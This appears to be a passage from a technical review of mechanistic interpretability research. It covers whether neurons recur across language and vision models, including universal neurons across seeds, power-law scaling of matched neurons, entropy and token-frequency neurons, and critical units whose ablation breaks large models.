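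The most common family is unigram neurons, which activate on a particular word or part of a word and are mostly in the first two layers. A common word such as "on" can be four tokens, depending on capitalisation and whether a space comes before it, and some unigram neurons treat these variants differently. Alphabet neurons, a subclass, respond most strongly to a single letter and more weakly to tokens beginning with it. Gurnee and colleagues found universal alphabet neurons for 18 of the 26 letters.

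Previous-token neurons, like the comma neuron, respond to the token before the current one and are most common in layers 4 to 6. Position neurons, in the first three layers, respond to a token's position in the text, whatever the token. Syntax neurons, which occur at all depths, respond to negation, plurals or verb forms. Semantic neurons respond to a topic or type of text, such as medical abstracts, text in languages other than English, or places in Canada. Nearly all the universal neurons in late layers raise or lower the probability of some group of tokens.

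It is not very surprising that many of these neurons recur. Models with the same tokenizer all receive "on" as the same token, so it would be odd if none of their neurons responded to it in a similar way. It is more informative that neurons for medical text or Canadian places recur, because the model has to infer those from context. We can't tell from the tests how common such neurons are, since it is much easier to write an automatic test for a letter than for a topic, and Gurnee and colleagues say that they left many interpretable neurons unclassified.

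The share of universal neurons also counts neurons rather than features. Several universal neurons often respond to the same word, so the 1,253 found represent fewer than 1,253 distinct findings. Few have identical weights, so Gurnee and colleagues think it more likely either that the near-duplicates differ on rarer features or that the model averages them to reduce error.

*Complete or Sparse* (2026) also supports the link between a neuron recurring and having one clear meaning. It scored neurons in GPT-2, Pythia-70M and TinyLlama for how coherent their responses were, and found that higher-scoring neurons tended to have better matches in the other models, though the relationship was weaker than in image models.

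### When universal neurons appear, and what removing them does

Nandan and colleagues followed the five small GPT-2 models through training. At 100,000 steps, a quarter of the way through, 4.7% of neurons had an excess correlation above 0.5. The share rose to 5.6% at 200,000 steps and 5.7% at 300,000. At the first checkpoint, it was already more than four-fifths of its final value. Nandan and colleagues call this early emergence, but without an earlier checkpoint they can't show whether these neurons formed in the first thousand steps or gradually over the first hundred thousand.

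Over 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next, and over 90% were in the last two layers. If universality at the two checkpoints were unrelated, only about 6% would have stayed universal. The middle layers were less stable. Some of the neurons that dropped out may have changed very little, because a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 is enough to lose the label.

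Ablating the universal neurons raised prediction error substantially, and it shifted the predicted probabilities far more than ablating non-universal ones did. The first layer was by far the most sensitive. This fits Gurnee and colleagues' suggestion that early unigram neurons extend the token embedding, since every later layer would then depend on them.

The comparison with non-universal neurons is harder to interpret. The paper reports that ablating all of these neurons, which would be about 94% of the total, had minimal effect. If that is literally true, GPT-2 works almost as well without most of its feed-forward computation, which would be a much more remarkable finding than the one in the paper's title. The method section calls these neurons a control but does not give the number ablated. If the control group was as small as the universal group, the minimal effect is unsurprising. Universal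 neurons also have larger weights, so removing them should do more damage than removing the same number of random neurons. A fairer control would match the two groups on number of neurons, layer and weight size.

### Attention heads agree on timing more than on place

Trott ran a similar comparison on attention heads that attend to the previous token. It covered nine seeds at each of four Pythia sizes (14M, 70M, 160M and 410M), with 16 checkpoints per model. Trott measured the average share of each head's attention that went to the previous token in a set of English stories, then followed the strongest head in each model through training.

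These heads appeared at nearly the same time in every model. Attention to the preceding token rose sharply at around 1,000 steps (about 2 billion tokens), and almost always between 512 and 2,000 steps. The training curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between models of different sizes. The shared onset is better evidence than these correlations, since any two curves that start low, rise once and level off will correlate highly. Larger models developed the heads slightly earlier and reached higher peaks.

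The heads' locations varied much more. In Pythia-14M they formed in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others, and their locations agreed little across model sizes. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) found similarly consistent timing but varying locations for heads that help to separate word senses, for example by attending from "lamb" to "marinated" or "friendly". In all nine seeds of Pythia-14M, attention to the informative word changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000, but the strongest head was in layer 3 in about half the seeds and in layer 4 in the others.

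These two results are probably related. In the test sentences the informative word comes immediately before the ambiguous one, so a head that always attends to the preceding token would score well. One of the two main heads in the standard Pythia-14M did this. When Rivière and Trott changed the phrase to "friendly sort of lamb", its attention moved to "of". They showed by ablation that the two heads mattered in the standard model, but they did not repeat the ablation in the other seeds. Trott did not test what the preceding-token heads contribute to predictions.

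These studies tested different things, so they don't show that attention heads replicate and neurons don't. Trott tested whether each model has some head of a given type, while Gurnee and colleagues tested whether individual neurons have close partners. Testing whether every copy of GPT-2 has some neuron for commas would be much closer to what Trott did, and every copy may well have one.

*Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* is a closer parallel because it matched individual heads. It compared up to 50 training runs of each design, matching each head to the most similar one in the same layer of the other runs. In one eight-layer model, the average similarity was 1.0 in the first layer but only about 0.70 in the fifth. Attention weights are never negative, so even unrelated heads have some similarity on this measure, and a score of 0.70 reflects less agreement than it seems to. The middle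 layers were also the least stable in Nandan and colleagues' study, and Li and colleagues' worst layer was the fourth of five.

The same paper reports that heads became considerably more stable when training used AdamW, an optimiser that shrinks weights at every step. Agreement between seeds therefore depends on how a model is trained, and other models could show higher agreement than GPT-2.

A new seed may change a model more than instruction tuning does. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) compared how models distribute attention over the tokens of a document. Agreement was 0.97 between a base model and its instruction-tuned version, 0.82 between Pythia models that differed only in seed, and 0.76 between models with different developers, data and tokenizers. The seed comparison used longer documents, so the figures aren't exactly comparable. Instruction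 tuning probably changes less because it starts from the trained weights. A finding about a base model may therefore carry over to its instruction-tuned version more easily than to a second training run of the same base model.

### What a low share of matches means

The five copies of GPT-2 medium can work in similar ways even though only 1.3% of neurons pass the matching test, because a neuron fails if another copy splits its role among several neurons or mixes it with other features. Other measures show more agreement. In the attention-head study, the residual stream was much more stable than the heads that write to it. In GPT-2 medium, the proportions of neurons that promote or suppress particular tokens change with depth in nearly the same way in all five copies. Dravid and colleagues also warn against treating matched neurons as a full account of what models share.

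Models that differ only in random seed make somewhat different predictions. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured how far apart their predicted probabilities were during training. The predictions first became more alike, then diverged sharply, and then slowly converged again, except in the smaller models, which never reconverged. Larger models reconverged faster. Predictions agreed more on frequent words and function words (such as "the" and "of") than on rare words and content words. Some of the unmatched neurons could therefore reflect real differences in what the models learned.

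The share of neurons counted as universal also depends heavily on the cut-off. In Nandan and colleagues' counts, each increase of 0.1 roughly halved that share, so there is no natural gap between universal neurons and the rest. A cut-off of 0.5 is also quite strict. If the random baseline is 0.2, for example, a neuron needs an average best correlation of 0.7. By Dravid and colleagues' formula, a single shared feature would then have to account for about 70% of the variance in both neurons. A neuron would fail if that feature accounted for half the variance in each copy, though many researchers would willingly name the neuron after the feature.

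A neuron picked at random from GPT-2 medium has about a 1 in 80 chance of being universal. The chance should be higher for neurons in published findings, because researchers choose neurons with a clear meaning, and those seem more likely to recur. It is hard to say how much higher. Gurnee and colleagues found that universal neurons are usually interpretable, but we can't infer from that how many interpretable neurons are universal. The alphabet neurons give a small hint, since eight of the 26 letters had no neuron above the cut-off, even though a letter is such a simple feature.

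## How many neurons recur across model families, and how does size change the number?

Some neurons match across model families, even though models from different families may have different architectures, tokenizers and training text. Two copies of GPT-2 trained from different seeds share all three.

Early evidence came from image models. *Rosetta Neurons* (2023) compared eight, five that analyse images and three that generate them. Some had learned from category labels, others from captions or unlabelled images. The study ran the analysing models on 1,600 images from a generator, looked for units that matched the generator's, and merged near-duplicates. This typically left about 50 shared concepts for each kind of image. In pictures of people holding a fish, for example, the matching units included ones for heads, hands, shirts, the fish, outlines, shading and skin tone.

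These units seemed to affect the generated images. When the researchers adjusted a generator's input to lower one unit's activation, beer disappeared from a glass or food from a plate. This is weaker evidence than ablation, because changing the input changes other units too, but editing the units directly left visible flaws in the images. Some matches were misleading. In one photo of a dog whose tongue wasn't visible, two matched units activated where the tongue would normally be, so they may have been responding to the surroundings.

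### Counting matches as models grow

In 2026, Dravid and colleagues extended the search for matching neurons to language models and examined how the number of matches changes with model size. They paired models of similar size from different families, ran about 10 million tokens of the Pile through each pair, and counted the pairs of neurons that were each other's best match. They also compared three families at once, counting the neurons in one model that had a match in both of the others.

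| Families | Smallest models | Largest models | Sizes compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, OPT | 160M, 125M | 12B, 13B | 6 |
| OPT, Qwen2.5 | 1.3B, 1.5B | 30B, 32B | 5 |
| Pythia, GPT-2 | 160M, 124M | 1.4B, 1.5B | 3 |
| Pythia, OPT, Qwen2.5 | 1.4B, 1.3B, 1.5B | 12B, 13B, 14B | 4 |
| Pythia, OPT, GPT-2 | 160M, 125M, 124M | 1.4B, 1.3B, 1.5B | 3 |

In every row, the number of matches R grew with size according to a power law,

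R = c x^α

where x is the average number of neurons in the models compared, c is a constant, and α is between about 0.5 and 0.7. An α of 1 would mean that matched neurons were a constant share of the total. With α below 1, their number grows but their share shrinks.

If α is 0.6 and the number of neurons rises fifty-fold, the number of matches rises by a factor of 50^0.6, or about 10.5, and their share falls to 10.5/50, or about a fifth, of what it was. The share would fall to about a seventh of what it was at an α of 0.5, and to just under a third at 0.7. The whole study covers a roughly fifty-fold range, from about 40 thousand neurons to 2 million, although no single row of the table covers all of it.

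The power laws fit closely, with R² (the share of variation a fit explains) around 0.99, but a close fit is easier to get here because each fit has two adjustable numbers and two of the five curves have only three points. The similar exponents are better evidence, though the rows overlap and so aren't independent. The comparisons with Qwen2.5 follow the same pattern, even though Qwen2.5 has gated neurons and a much larger vocabulary than the other three families.

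The same pattern appeared in vision models with 80 million to 5 billion parameters. Dravid and colleagues matched three families of image-analysing models (OpenCLIP, DINOv2 and Pixio) with diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise. The 2023 search had failed on diffusion models, possibly because they usually work in many small steps, each starting from a partly finished image. The new study used one-step versions. Using 50,000 generated images, it again found exponents between about 0.5 and 0.7. Generated images may differ from the photographs the other models learned from, but in a check on two of those models, generated images gave about 93% as many matches as real ones.

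Dravid and colleagues emphasise the exponent over the number of matches because c depends heavily on the families and the set-up. For OpenCLIP, the study drew five separate samples of 100 matches at every size, so each size had at least 500 matches. In the smallest model, that is more than 1% of the neurons.

### Is the shrinking share real?

The null tests on untrained models and shuffled text rule out chance matches as the reason the number of recurring neurons grows, but they don't explain why the share falls. The matching method could partly cause the fall. If larger models have more near-duplicate neurons for each feature, the mutual rule will count only a few from each group, and the share will fall even if every duplicate recurs. On Pythia and OPT, Dravid and colleagues tested a looser rule that only required two neurons to be among each other's k best matches. This rule produced more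 matches, but the exponent stayed well below 1, so duplicates probably don't explain the whole effect.

The amount of text is another possible cause. The study used about 10 million tokens at every size. If larger models have more neurons for rare features, some of those neurons may have activated too few times to be matched reliably, which would make α look smaller than it is. Dravid and colleagues varied the amount of text for only one pair, Pythia-6.9B and OPT-6.7B. Doing the same for a small pair and a very large one would show whether α depends on the amount of text.

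The counts from different seeds of GPT-2 fit the law poorly. GPT-2 medium has 2.7 times as many neurons as GPT-2 small, so an exponent of 0.6 predicts about 1.8 times as many recurring neurons, but it had 18% fewer than GPT-2 small. This is only weak evidence against the law, because the seed study used excess correlation instead of mutual matching and GPT-2 small has unusually many near-duplicates.

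None of the 2026 comparisons paired two seeds of the same model, so we can't tell how many more matches are lost by switching families than by changing the seed alone. The extra Pythia seeds would make this easy to test, at least for the smaller models.

### A model of why the number grows slowly

Dravid and colleagues explain the power law with a model of how a network in superposition divides its limited capacity among features.

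Rank the features by how much they help the network predict, with r = 1 the most useful. The model assumes that importance falls as a power of rank,

w_r = C r^(−β), with β greater than 1

where C is a constant. Next, take the neuron that represents feature r most cleanly. The feature's isolation, s_r, is the variance in that neuron's activation due to feature r, divided by the variance due to everything else. If s_r is 3, the feature accounts for 75% of the neuron's variance. By the formula for mixed neurons given earlier, two neurons like this in different models would have a correlation of 0.75.

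Isolating a feature has a benefit of

w_r log(1 + s_r)

The logarithm comes from treating the neuron as a noisy measurement of the feature. If the feature and the noise both follow bell curves, the measurement reduces uncertainty about the feature by an amount proportional to log(1 + s_r). Equal increases in s_r therefore add less as s_r grows. Raising s_r from 0 to 1 adds 0.69 to the logarithm, while raising it from 9 to 10 adds only 0.10.

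The network also has a budget. Normalisation limits how much its N neurons can vary in total, and the model assumes that every neuron has some irreducible noise. Together these limit the total isolation to an amount proportional to N:

Σ s_r ≤ κN

where κ is a constant. The best way to spend this budget is to keep adding isolation wherever it helps most. At the optimum, a little more isolation is worth the same for every feature that has any, so w_r / (1 + s_r) equals some constant λ. Solving for s_r gives

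s_r = (r₀ / r)^β − 1 for features ranked above r₀, and 0 for the rest

where r₀ is the rank at which isolation reaches zero. To find r₀, add up the isolation of all the features and set the total equal to the budget. Treating the sum as an integral from 1 to r₀ gives

κN = (r₀^β − β r₀) / (β − 1) + 1

When r₀ is large, the r₀^β term dominates, so r₀ grows in proportion to N^(1/β).

Finally, suppose a feature produces a match between two models when its isolation is at least some threshold τ. The threshold must be above 1, so that a matched feature accounts for more than half of its neuron's variance and no two matched features share a neuron. Setting s_r equal to τ shows that features produce matches down to rank r₀ / (1 + τ)^(1/β), so the number of matched neurons also grows as N^(1/β).

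For example, if β = 2, κ = 1 and τ = 3, the budget equation becomes N = (r₀ − 1)². With 10,000 neurons, r₀ is 101 and about 50 features reach the threshold. Increasing the number of neurons a hundredfold, to a million, raises r₀ to 1,001 and increases the number of matches tenfold, to about 500.

| Feature's rank | Isolation with 10,000 neurons | Isolation with 1,000,000 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 101 | 10,019 |
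| 75 | 0.8 | 177 |
| 400 | 0 | 5.3 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 0 |

The 10th feature is above the threshold of 3 in both networks but far cleaner in the larger one. The 75th and 400th features reach the threshold only in the larger network, and the 2,000th has no clean neuron in either.

### What the explanation depends on

The exponent α equals 1/β, so the observed exponents imply a β between about 1.4 and 2, but Dravid and colleagues did not measure β separately. Their model therefore explains why a power law is plausible but does not predict that α should be near 0.6. An independent estimate of how quickly features become less useful would be a much stronger test.

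The logarithm also matters a great deal. In the same bell-curve setting, a neuron's reading of a feature reduces the squared error in estimating that feature by a fraction s_r / (1 + s_r). If we use this as the benefit instead, the optimum becomes

s_r = (r₀ / r)^(β/2) − 1

For any β below 2, r₀ then grows in proportion to N, and the share of matched neurons stays constant. The observed exponents would need a β between about 2.9 and 4. The logarithm is a reasonable choice for language models because they are trained to minimise a logarithmic measure of prediction error, but that measure applies to the next token, not to each internal feature.

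The model also assumes that the two networks rank features in the same order and mix the less important ones independently. This is a strong assumption for families trained on different texts. If the rankings differ, a feature could have a dedicated neuron in one network and none in the other.

Dravid and colleagues checked the theory on artificial activations with up to 131,072 neurons. They gave each neuron the isolation that the theory predicts, added random interference, and ran their usual matching procedure. The exponents were within about 0.05 of 1/β. This shows that mutual matching can pick out well-isolated features, but not that training divides capacity in this way, because the researchers built that division into the data.

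### Matched neurons become more selective

The theory also predicts that as models grow, matched neurons will respond more selectively to single features, while the remaining neurons will still respond to a mix of features. Dravid and colleagues call this the neuron polarization effect.

For language models, they measured selectivity by the excess kurtosis of a neuron's effect on the vocabulary, which is high if the neuron mainly affects a few tokens. The average excess kurtosis of matched neurons rose with model size in Pythia, OPT and Qwen2.5, while that of unmatched neurons stayed near zero.

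For vision models, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 the 20 images that most activated a neuron, with maps of where the neuron responded, and asked whether one visual feature explained them all. As model size increased, the share of matched neurons that passed this test rose and the share of unmatched neurons that passed fell. To check GPT-5.4's judgments, the researchers asked it to predict which of ten new images would activate a neuron, and it was right 79% of the time, against 50% for guessing. It is therefore a useful but noisy judge, better suited to comparing large groups of neurons than to classifying single ones.

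High kurtosis is an indirect sign that a neuron has one meaning. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) tested this link on neurons that earlier researchers had linked to single concepts. The median concept neuron had higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers in Llama-2-7B, and higher than 95% in OLMo-7B. But these concept neurons were known for their coherent effects on the vocabulary, which is close to what kurtosis measures, so some agreement was inevitable.

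Kurtosis would also miss early neurons that have one clear meaning but act mainly through later layers. An average can rise because only a few neurons become extreme, so the median would be a useful addition.

Separate work supports the claim about unmatched neurons. Wang, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Towards Emergence*, examined 1,000 randomly chosen neurons at each of six Pythia sizes, from 70M to 6.9B. For each neuron, they found the category of text it responded to most distinctively, such as one programming language, and measured how far its responses to that category differed from its responses in general. The difference was smaller in larger models. Random samples should consist mostly of unmatched neurons, so polarization predicts this result. But the test covered only three sets of labelled categories, so a neuron that specialised in something narrower would look unselective.

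*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) searched Pythia models of the same range of sizes for neurons that detect each of over 100 features, and found such narrowing. Some features seemed to split as models grew. A small model might have one neuron for text in capital letters, for example, while a larger one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in computer code and shouting. Other features gained a dedicated neuron only in larger models, and many showed no clear change.

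Individual neurons can also matter less in larger models. In the same study, ablating a single French neuron raised prediction error on French text by 8% in Pythia-70M but by only 0.2% in Pythia-6.9B. The larger model has over 40 times as many neurons, so it may have others with a similar function. A French neuron could therefore recur at every size even if only the smallest model relies heavily on it.

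*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* measured how well people could understand units in nine vision models and found no benefit from larger models. This is compatible with polarization, because if matched neurons become clearer but make up a smaller share of the total as models grow, the average neuron may be no easier to understand.

### Larger models share more specialised neurons

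If larger models can give clean neurons to less important features, their matched neurons should include more that respond to specialised subjects. Dravid and colleagues tested this by collecting the 20 passages that most activated each matched neuron and sorting the passages into categories by source. They scored each category by comparing its share of these passages with its share of the whole text, with 1 meaning the two shares are equal.

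Scores for code and mathematics rose with size in both Pythia and Qwen2.5, while ordinary prose and conversation became less prominent in Pythia. Random unmatched neurons showed no comparable shift. All the Pythia models trained on the same mixture and amount of text, so the larger ones had not seen more code. The result for code is more convincing than the one for mathematics, because the mathematics category contains only one dataset and makes up about 3% of the text.

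Dravid and colleagues also used a single matched neuron from Pythia-6.9B to find JavaScript in a collection of functions in six programming languages. The neuron's top passages were JavaScript. They ranked every function by the neuron's average activation and kept the highest-scoring ones until they had 16 million tokens, the amount of JavaScript in the collection. For comparison, they did the same with an unmatched neuron from the same layer that also seemed to respond to JavaScript.

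They scored each selection by F1, which combines the share of selected functions that are JavaScript with the share of all JavaScript functions that the selection included. They also trained the largest GPT-2 further on each selection and measured its perplexity on new JavaScript, where lower perplexity means less prediction error.

| Training text | F1 | Perplexity on JavaScript |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 6.73 |
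| Random functions | 0.06 | 3.59 |
| Chosen by the unmatched neuron | 0.09 | 3.23 |
| Chosen by the matched neuron | 0.98 | 3.02 |
| All the JavaScript | 1.00 | 3.01 |

The matched neuron detected JavaScript almost perfectly, even though the researchers had chosen it using different text. The unmatched neuron did barely better than chance because it also responded to PHP and other web code. Its role had looked much narrower from its top 20 passages, which is a good reason not to name a neuron after its strongest activations alone.

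This compares one neuron with only one other, so it can't show how much better matched neurons are in general. It also doesn't test replication directly, because the filter used only the Pythia neuron. The obvious next step is to run the filter with that neuron's partner in OPT-6.7B. If filtering with the partner selected the same functions, that would be strong evidence that the two neurons detect the same thing.

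### Where the law may not apply

The study compared only models of similar size, so it didn't measure how many neurons in GPT-2 small have a counterpart in Qwen2.5-32B. That comparison is closer to what someone reusing an old finding would need. If features split as models grow, one neuron in the small model may correspond to several in the large one, and there could be fewer matches than between two models of equal size.

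All the language models were also base models, so the study doesn't show whether matches survive instruction tuning or other later training.

Dravid and colleagues found one exception, DINOv3 (the successor to DINOv2), in which the number of matches did not rise steadily with size. DINOv3's training includes an extra constraint that keeps some internal representations similar to those from earlier in training. The researchers suspect that this changes how features are divided among neurons, but they did not test this by training the same model with and without the constraint. If they are right, the number of neurons that two models share depends on how the models were trained as well as their size, and a new training method could change the exponent or remove the trend.

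## Do neurons that control the model's output reappear in other models?

The counts of universal and Rosetta Neurons come from matching neurons by the text that activates them. Neurons defined by their effect on the prediction may be easier to look for in a new model, because nearly all language models end with the same three steps: normalisation, the unembedding, and softmax. Softmax makes each token's probability proportional to e raised to that token's score.

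### How an entropy neuron lowers confidence

Entropy neurons have large weights and raise the entropy of the model's prediction with almost no direct effect on any token's score. Gurnee and colleagues tested one in the last layer of GPT-2 by fixing its activation at a series of values. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) worked out the mechanism in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*.

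The unembedding of GPT-2 small turns the 768 numbers in the residual stream into 50,257 scores, and some directions in the residual stream affect these scores much more than others. Stolfo and colleagues ranked the directions by the size of this effect and found that it fell almost to zero for the last dozen or so. They call these last directions the effective null space of the unembedding. A neuron that writes into this space barely changes the scores directly, and the six entropy neurons in the study write almost entirely into it.

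The neuron's output still makes the residual vector longer. The final normalisation divides the vector by a number that grows with its length, so everything else in the vector shrinks, including the parts that determine the scores. This moves the scores closer together and makes the probabilities more even.

For example, suppose that normalisation simply divides a vector by its length, that the length is 3, and that three tokens would score 12, 6 and 3 without the division. An entropy neuron then adds a vector of length 4 at right angles to the existing one, in a direction the unembedding ignores. By Pythagoras's theorem, the new length is √(3² + 4²) = 5.

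| | Neuron inactive | Neuron active |
|---|---|---|
| Length of residual vector | 3 | 5 |
| Scores after division | 4, 2, 1 | 2.4, 1.2, 0.6 |
| Probabilities | 0.84, 0.11, 0.04 | 0.68, 0.21, 0.11 |
| Entropy | 0.52 | 0.83 |

The top token's probability falls from 84% to 68%, but the token still ranks first because dividing every score by the same positive number doesn't change their order. Subtracting the same amount from every score would have left the probabilities unchanged, since softmax depends only on the differences between scores.

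### The first test across families

To find candidates, Stolfo and colleagues looked for last-layer neurons with large output weights whose cosines with the tokens' unembedding vectors varied very little. They then measured how much of each neuron's effect depended on normalisation:

mediated share = 1 − DE / TE

TE, the total effect, is the average absolute change in prediction error when the neuron's activation is fixed at its mean. DE, the direct effect, is the same quantity with the normalisation's divisor held at its original value. If TE is 0.05 and DE is 0.01, the mediated share is 80%.

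In GPT-2 small, freezing the normalisation divisor greatly changed the effect of the entropy neurons but barely changed that of 100 randomly chosen neurons. Stolfo and colleagues repeated the analysis on GPT-2 medium, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1B, Phi-2 (a Microsoft model), Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B. Every model had a group of neurons that wrote mainly into the null space and acted partly through normalisation. Normalisation mediated about 80% of these neurons' effect in GPT-2 small, Phi-2 and Llama 2 7B, but only 30–40% in Pythia and Gemma.

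Whether a model uses gated neurons doesn't explain this difference. Llama 2 and Gemma both use gated neurons, and GPT-2 and Pythia both use ungated ones, yet the models within each pair differ. Stolfo and colleagues suspect that dropout during training is part of the reason. They compared the unembeddings of two versions of Pythia-160M that differed only in dropout, and the version trained with it had a more pronounced null space. Because they compared only the unembeddings, they didn't show that dropout produces more entropy neurons or stronger ones.

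They also stopped the strongest entropy neuron in GPT-2 small, and the strongest in Llama 2 7B, from rising above its average activation. Both models became more confident. Their loss fell slightly where the prediction was already right and rose where it was wrong, so both neurons seem to limit the loss from confident mistakes. This is good evidence of replication, because the same intervention had the same effect in two very different models.

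It is less clear whether the same things activate these neurons across models. When Stolfo and colleagues repeated 100-token passages in GPT-2 small, the activation of several entropy neurons changed during the second copy, where the next token is easy to predict. Capping one of these neurons reduced the entropy of the predictions by up to 70%. Its activation fell when they disabled attention heads that detect repetition. They did not run this experiment on the other models.

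### Entropy neurons in later models

Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, followed up the link with repetition in five models. They gave each model a false statement followed by the start of the same sentence, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". A model can copy "Italy", recall "France" from training, or produce something else. They fixed the entropy neurons at their average activations and counted how many answers changed category. As a control, they did the same with 100 random sets of the same number of neurons.

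| Model | Answers that changed category | Percentile among random sets |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 | 1.0% | 99 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.5% | 99 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.3% | 98 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.1% | 92.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.5% | 91 |

The paper concludes that the effect is consistently in the top 1% of the control distribution, but its figures support this only for Phi-1.5 and Llama-3-8B, with GPT-2 narrowly missing the top 1%. The effects are also small, as we might expect because these neurons rarely change the top token.

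The direction of the changes is more informative, because if entropy neurons hold back copying, ablating them should produce more copied answers. In Llama-3-8B, ablating them turned 6.2% of the answers that were neither copied nor remembered into copies, compared with 0.2% for random neurons. GPT-2, Phi-1.5 and Pythia showed the same pattern less strongly. In Mistral-7B, none of these answers became copies, but 2.2% of the remembered ones did, compared with 0.6% for random neurons.

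The results also depend on how the neurons are ablated. When Tighidet and colleagues set each neuron to its median activation instead of its mean, Llama-3-8B fell from the 99th percentile to the 84th, and Pythia-1.4B fell from 92.5 to 74.5. The claim that entropy neurons suppress copying is therefore well supported in GPT-2 and Phi-1.5 but uncertain in the other models tested.

Llama-3-8B also differs from the original description. The neurons that write into its null space have smaller output weights than other neurons in the layer, so Tighidet and colleagues dropped the requirement that these weights be large. A neuron with small output weights adds little to the length of the residual vector unless its activations are large. The researchers did not repeat the test with a frozen divisor, so we don't know whether these neurons act through normalisation as GPT-2's do.

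Directions found by a sparse autoencoder in Gemma 2 2B show evidence of the same mechanism. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) reports that some latents near the end of the model point into the null space and shift the entropy much more than random latents do. The shift shrinks when the normalisation is frozen. One latent has by far the largest effect and others have almost none, so pointing into the null space isn't enough to give a latent a large effect.

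Entropy neurons also seem to survive instruction tuning and other post-training. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compared base models from the Llama and Mistral families with their post-trained versions. In each model, it took the quarter of last-layer neurons with the largest weights and selected the ten whose effects on the scores were most uniform. This procedure returns ten neurons for any model, so the evidence that entropy neurons survive is the heavy overlap between the base and post-trained lists. Post-training changes how confident models are, and the paper concludes that entropy neurons can't explain the change. That conclusion is based on the neurons' weights, and post-training could still change how often they activate.

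### Token frequency neurons

Stolfo and colleagues also found token frequency neurons, which adjust confidence without using the null space. When a model can't predict the next token with confidence, a sensible fallback is to give each token a probability equal to its frequency in general text. A token frequency neuron moves the prediction towards or away from this fallback by changing each token's score in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency.

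Stolfo and colleagues looked for neurons that act mainly through token frequency. They ablated last-layer neurons one at a time, with and without keeping the scores fixed along the frequency direction (the list of all tokens' log frequencies, centred on zero), and picked out those whose ablation had much less effect when the scores were fixed. They found such neurons in Pythia-410M, Pythia-1B and GPT-2 small. Ablating them moved the model's predictions closer to or further from the token frequency distribution about as much as ablating entropy neurons did in Pythia-1B, but much less in GPT-2 small.

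One neuron in Pythia-410M brings the model's predictions closer to overall token frequencies by making common tokens less likely. This works because the model, on average, predicts common tokens more often than they occur. A search limited to neurons that promote common tokens would have missed it.

Testing for token frequency neurons requires token frequencies from the model's training text, which developers rarely publish. EleutherAI published Pythia's, and researchers can estimate GPT-2's from a public imitation of its training data. The evidence therefore covers two families, both with ungated neurons. We don't yet know whether Llama or Qwen models have token frequency neurons, though frequencies estimated from general web text might be accurate enough to find out.

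In *Distributed Specialization*, Liu, Wang and Li (2025) ablated each last-layer neuron in models from the same two families and measured how much the error on rare tokens changed. When they ranked the neurons by the size of this change, about 1% had an unusually large effect, and the effect fell quickly across the rest. The ranking for common tokens had no such group at the top. The pattern appeared in several sizes of both GPT-2 and Pythia. This is weak replication, because the same search finds a similar group in each model but nobody has matched individual neurons across models. The measure also doesn't show whether the error rises or falls, so it can't separate neurons that promote rare words from neurons that adjust confidence generally.

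### A few units that models can't do without

*The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (Qin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger effect. Setting three units to zero in Qwen2.5-72B, or seven in Llama-3.3-70B, left the model unable to write. When asked for the capital of France, Llama produced a string of backslashes.

To find these critical neurons, Qin and colleagues took a 30-token passage from Wikipedia, added random noise to its embeddings 100 times, and ranked every unit by how much its activation changed on average. They then zeroed the top unit, the top two, and so on, until the model's perplexity on the passage had risen at least tenfold. They did this for 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, from the Llama 3, Gemma, Phi-3 and Qwen2.5 families and DeepSeek's distilled models. The distilled models are Qwen and Llama models trained further on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1. The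 table shows six of the 21 models, with perplexity measured on a larger sample of Wikipedia text.

| Model | Units zeroed | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 3 | 10.0 | 6 × 10²¹ |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 4 | 17.7 | 1.6 million |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7 | 5.4 | 3.9 million |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 3 | 18.2 | 1.8 million |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 45 | 7.4 | 101 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 3 | 10.2 | 22,400 |

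Perplexity rises by up to 20 orders of magnitude in Gemma-7B, although the paper's abstract attributes this figure to a 72-billion-parameter model. In Qwen2.5-72B, it rises by about three orders of magnitude, which is still a complete breakdown.

The number of units needed ranges from 3 to 45 and has no clear relationship with model size. Some of this variation probably comes from the search, which adds units in order of their sensitivity to noise, so an unimportant unit near the top of the ranking raises the count. Qin and colleagues tested every subset of the critical units only in Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B. In both, zeroing any three of the four critical units left perplexity at about 30 or less, while zeroing all four raised it to hundreds of thousands or more.

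In their controls, the damage depended on which units were zeroed. In three models of about 70 billion parameters, zeroing up to 1,000 units chosen at random, by activation size, or by gradient (how strongly perplexity responds to small changes in the unit) did far less damage than zeroing the units their search found. So did zeroing 1,000 attention units in three smaller models. The search found the same units from passages in different languages and on different subjects, as long as the passages were longer than about ten tokens.

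The seven units from Llama-3.3-70B also broke Llama-3-70B and Llama-3.1-70B, and the three from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct broke its base model. The units are at the same positions in each model. Because a unit's position is arbitrary, the matches suggest that the models share an ancestor whose weights already contained this dependence on them. They aren't evidence that separate training runs arrive at the same units.

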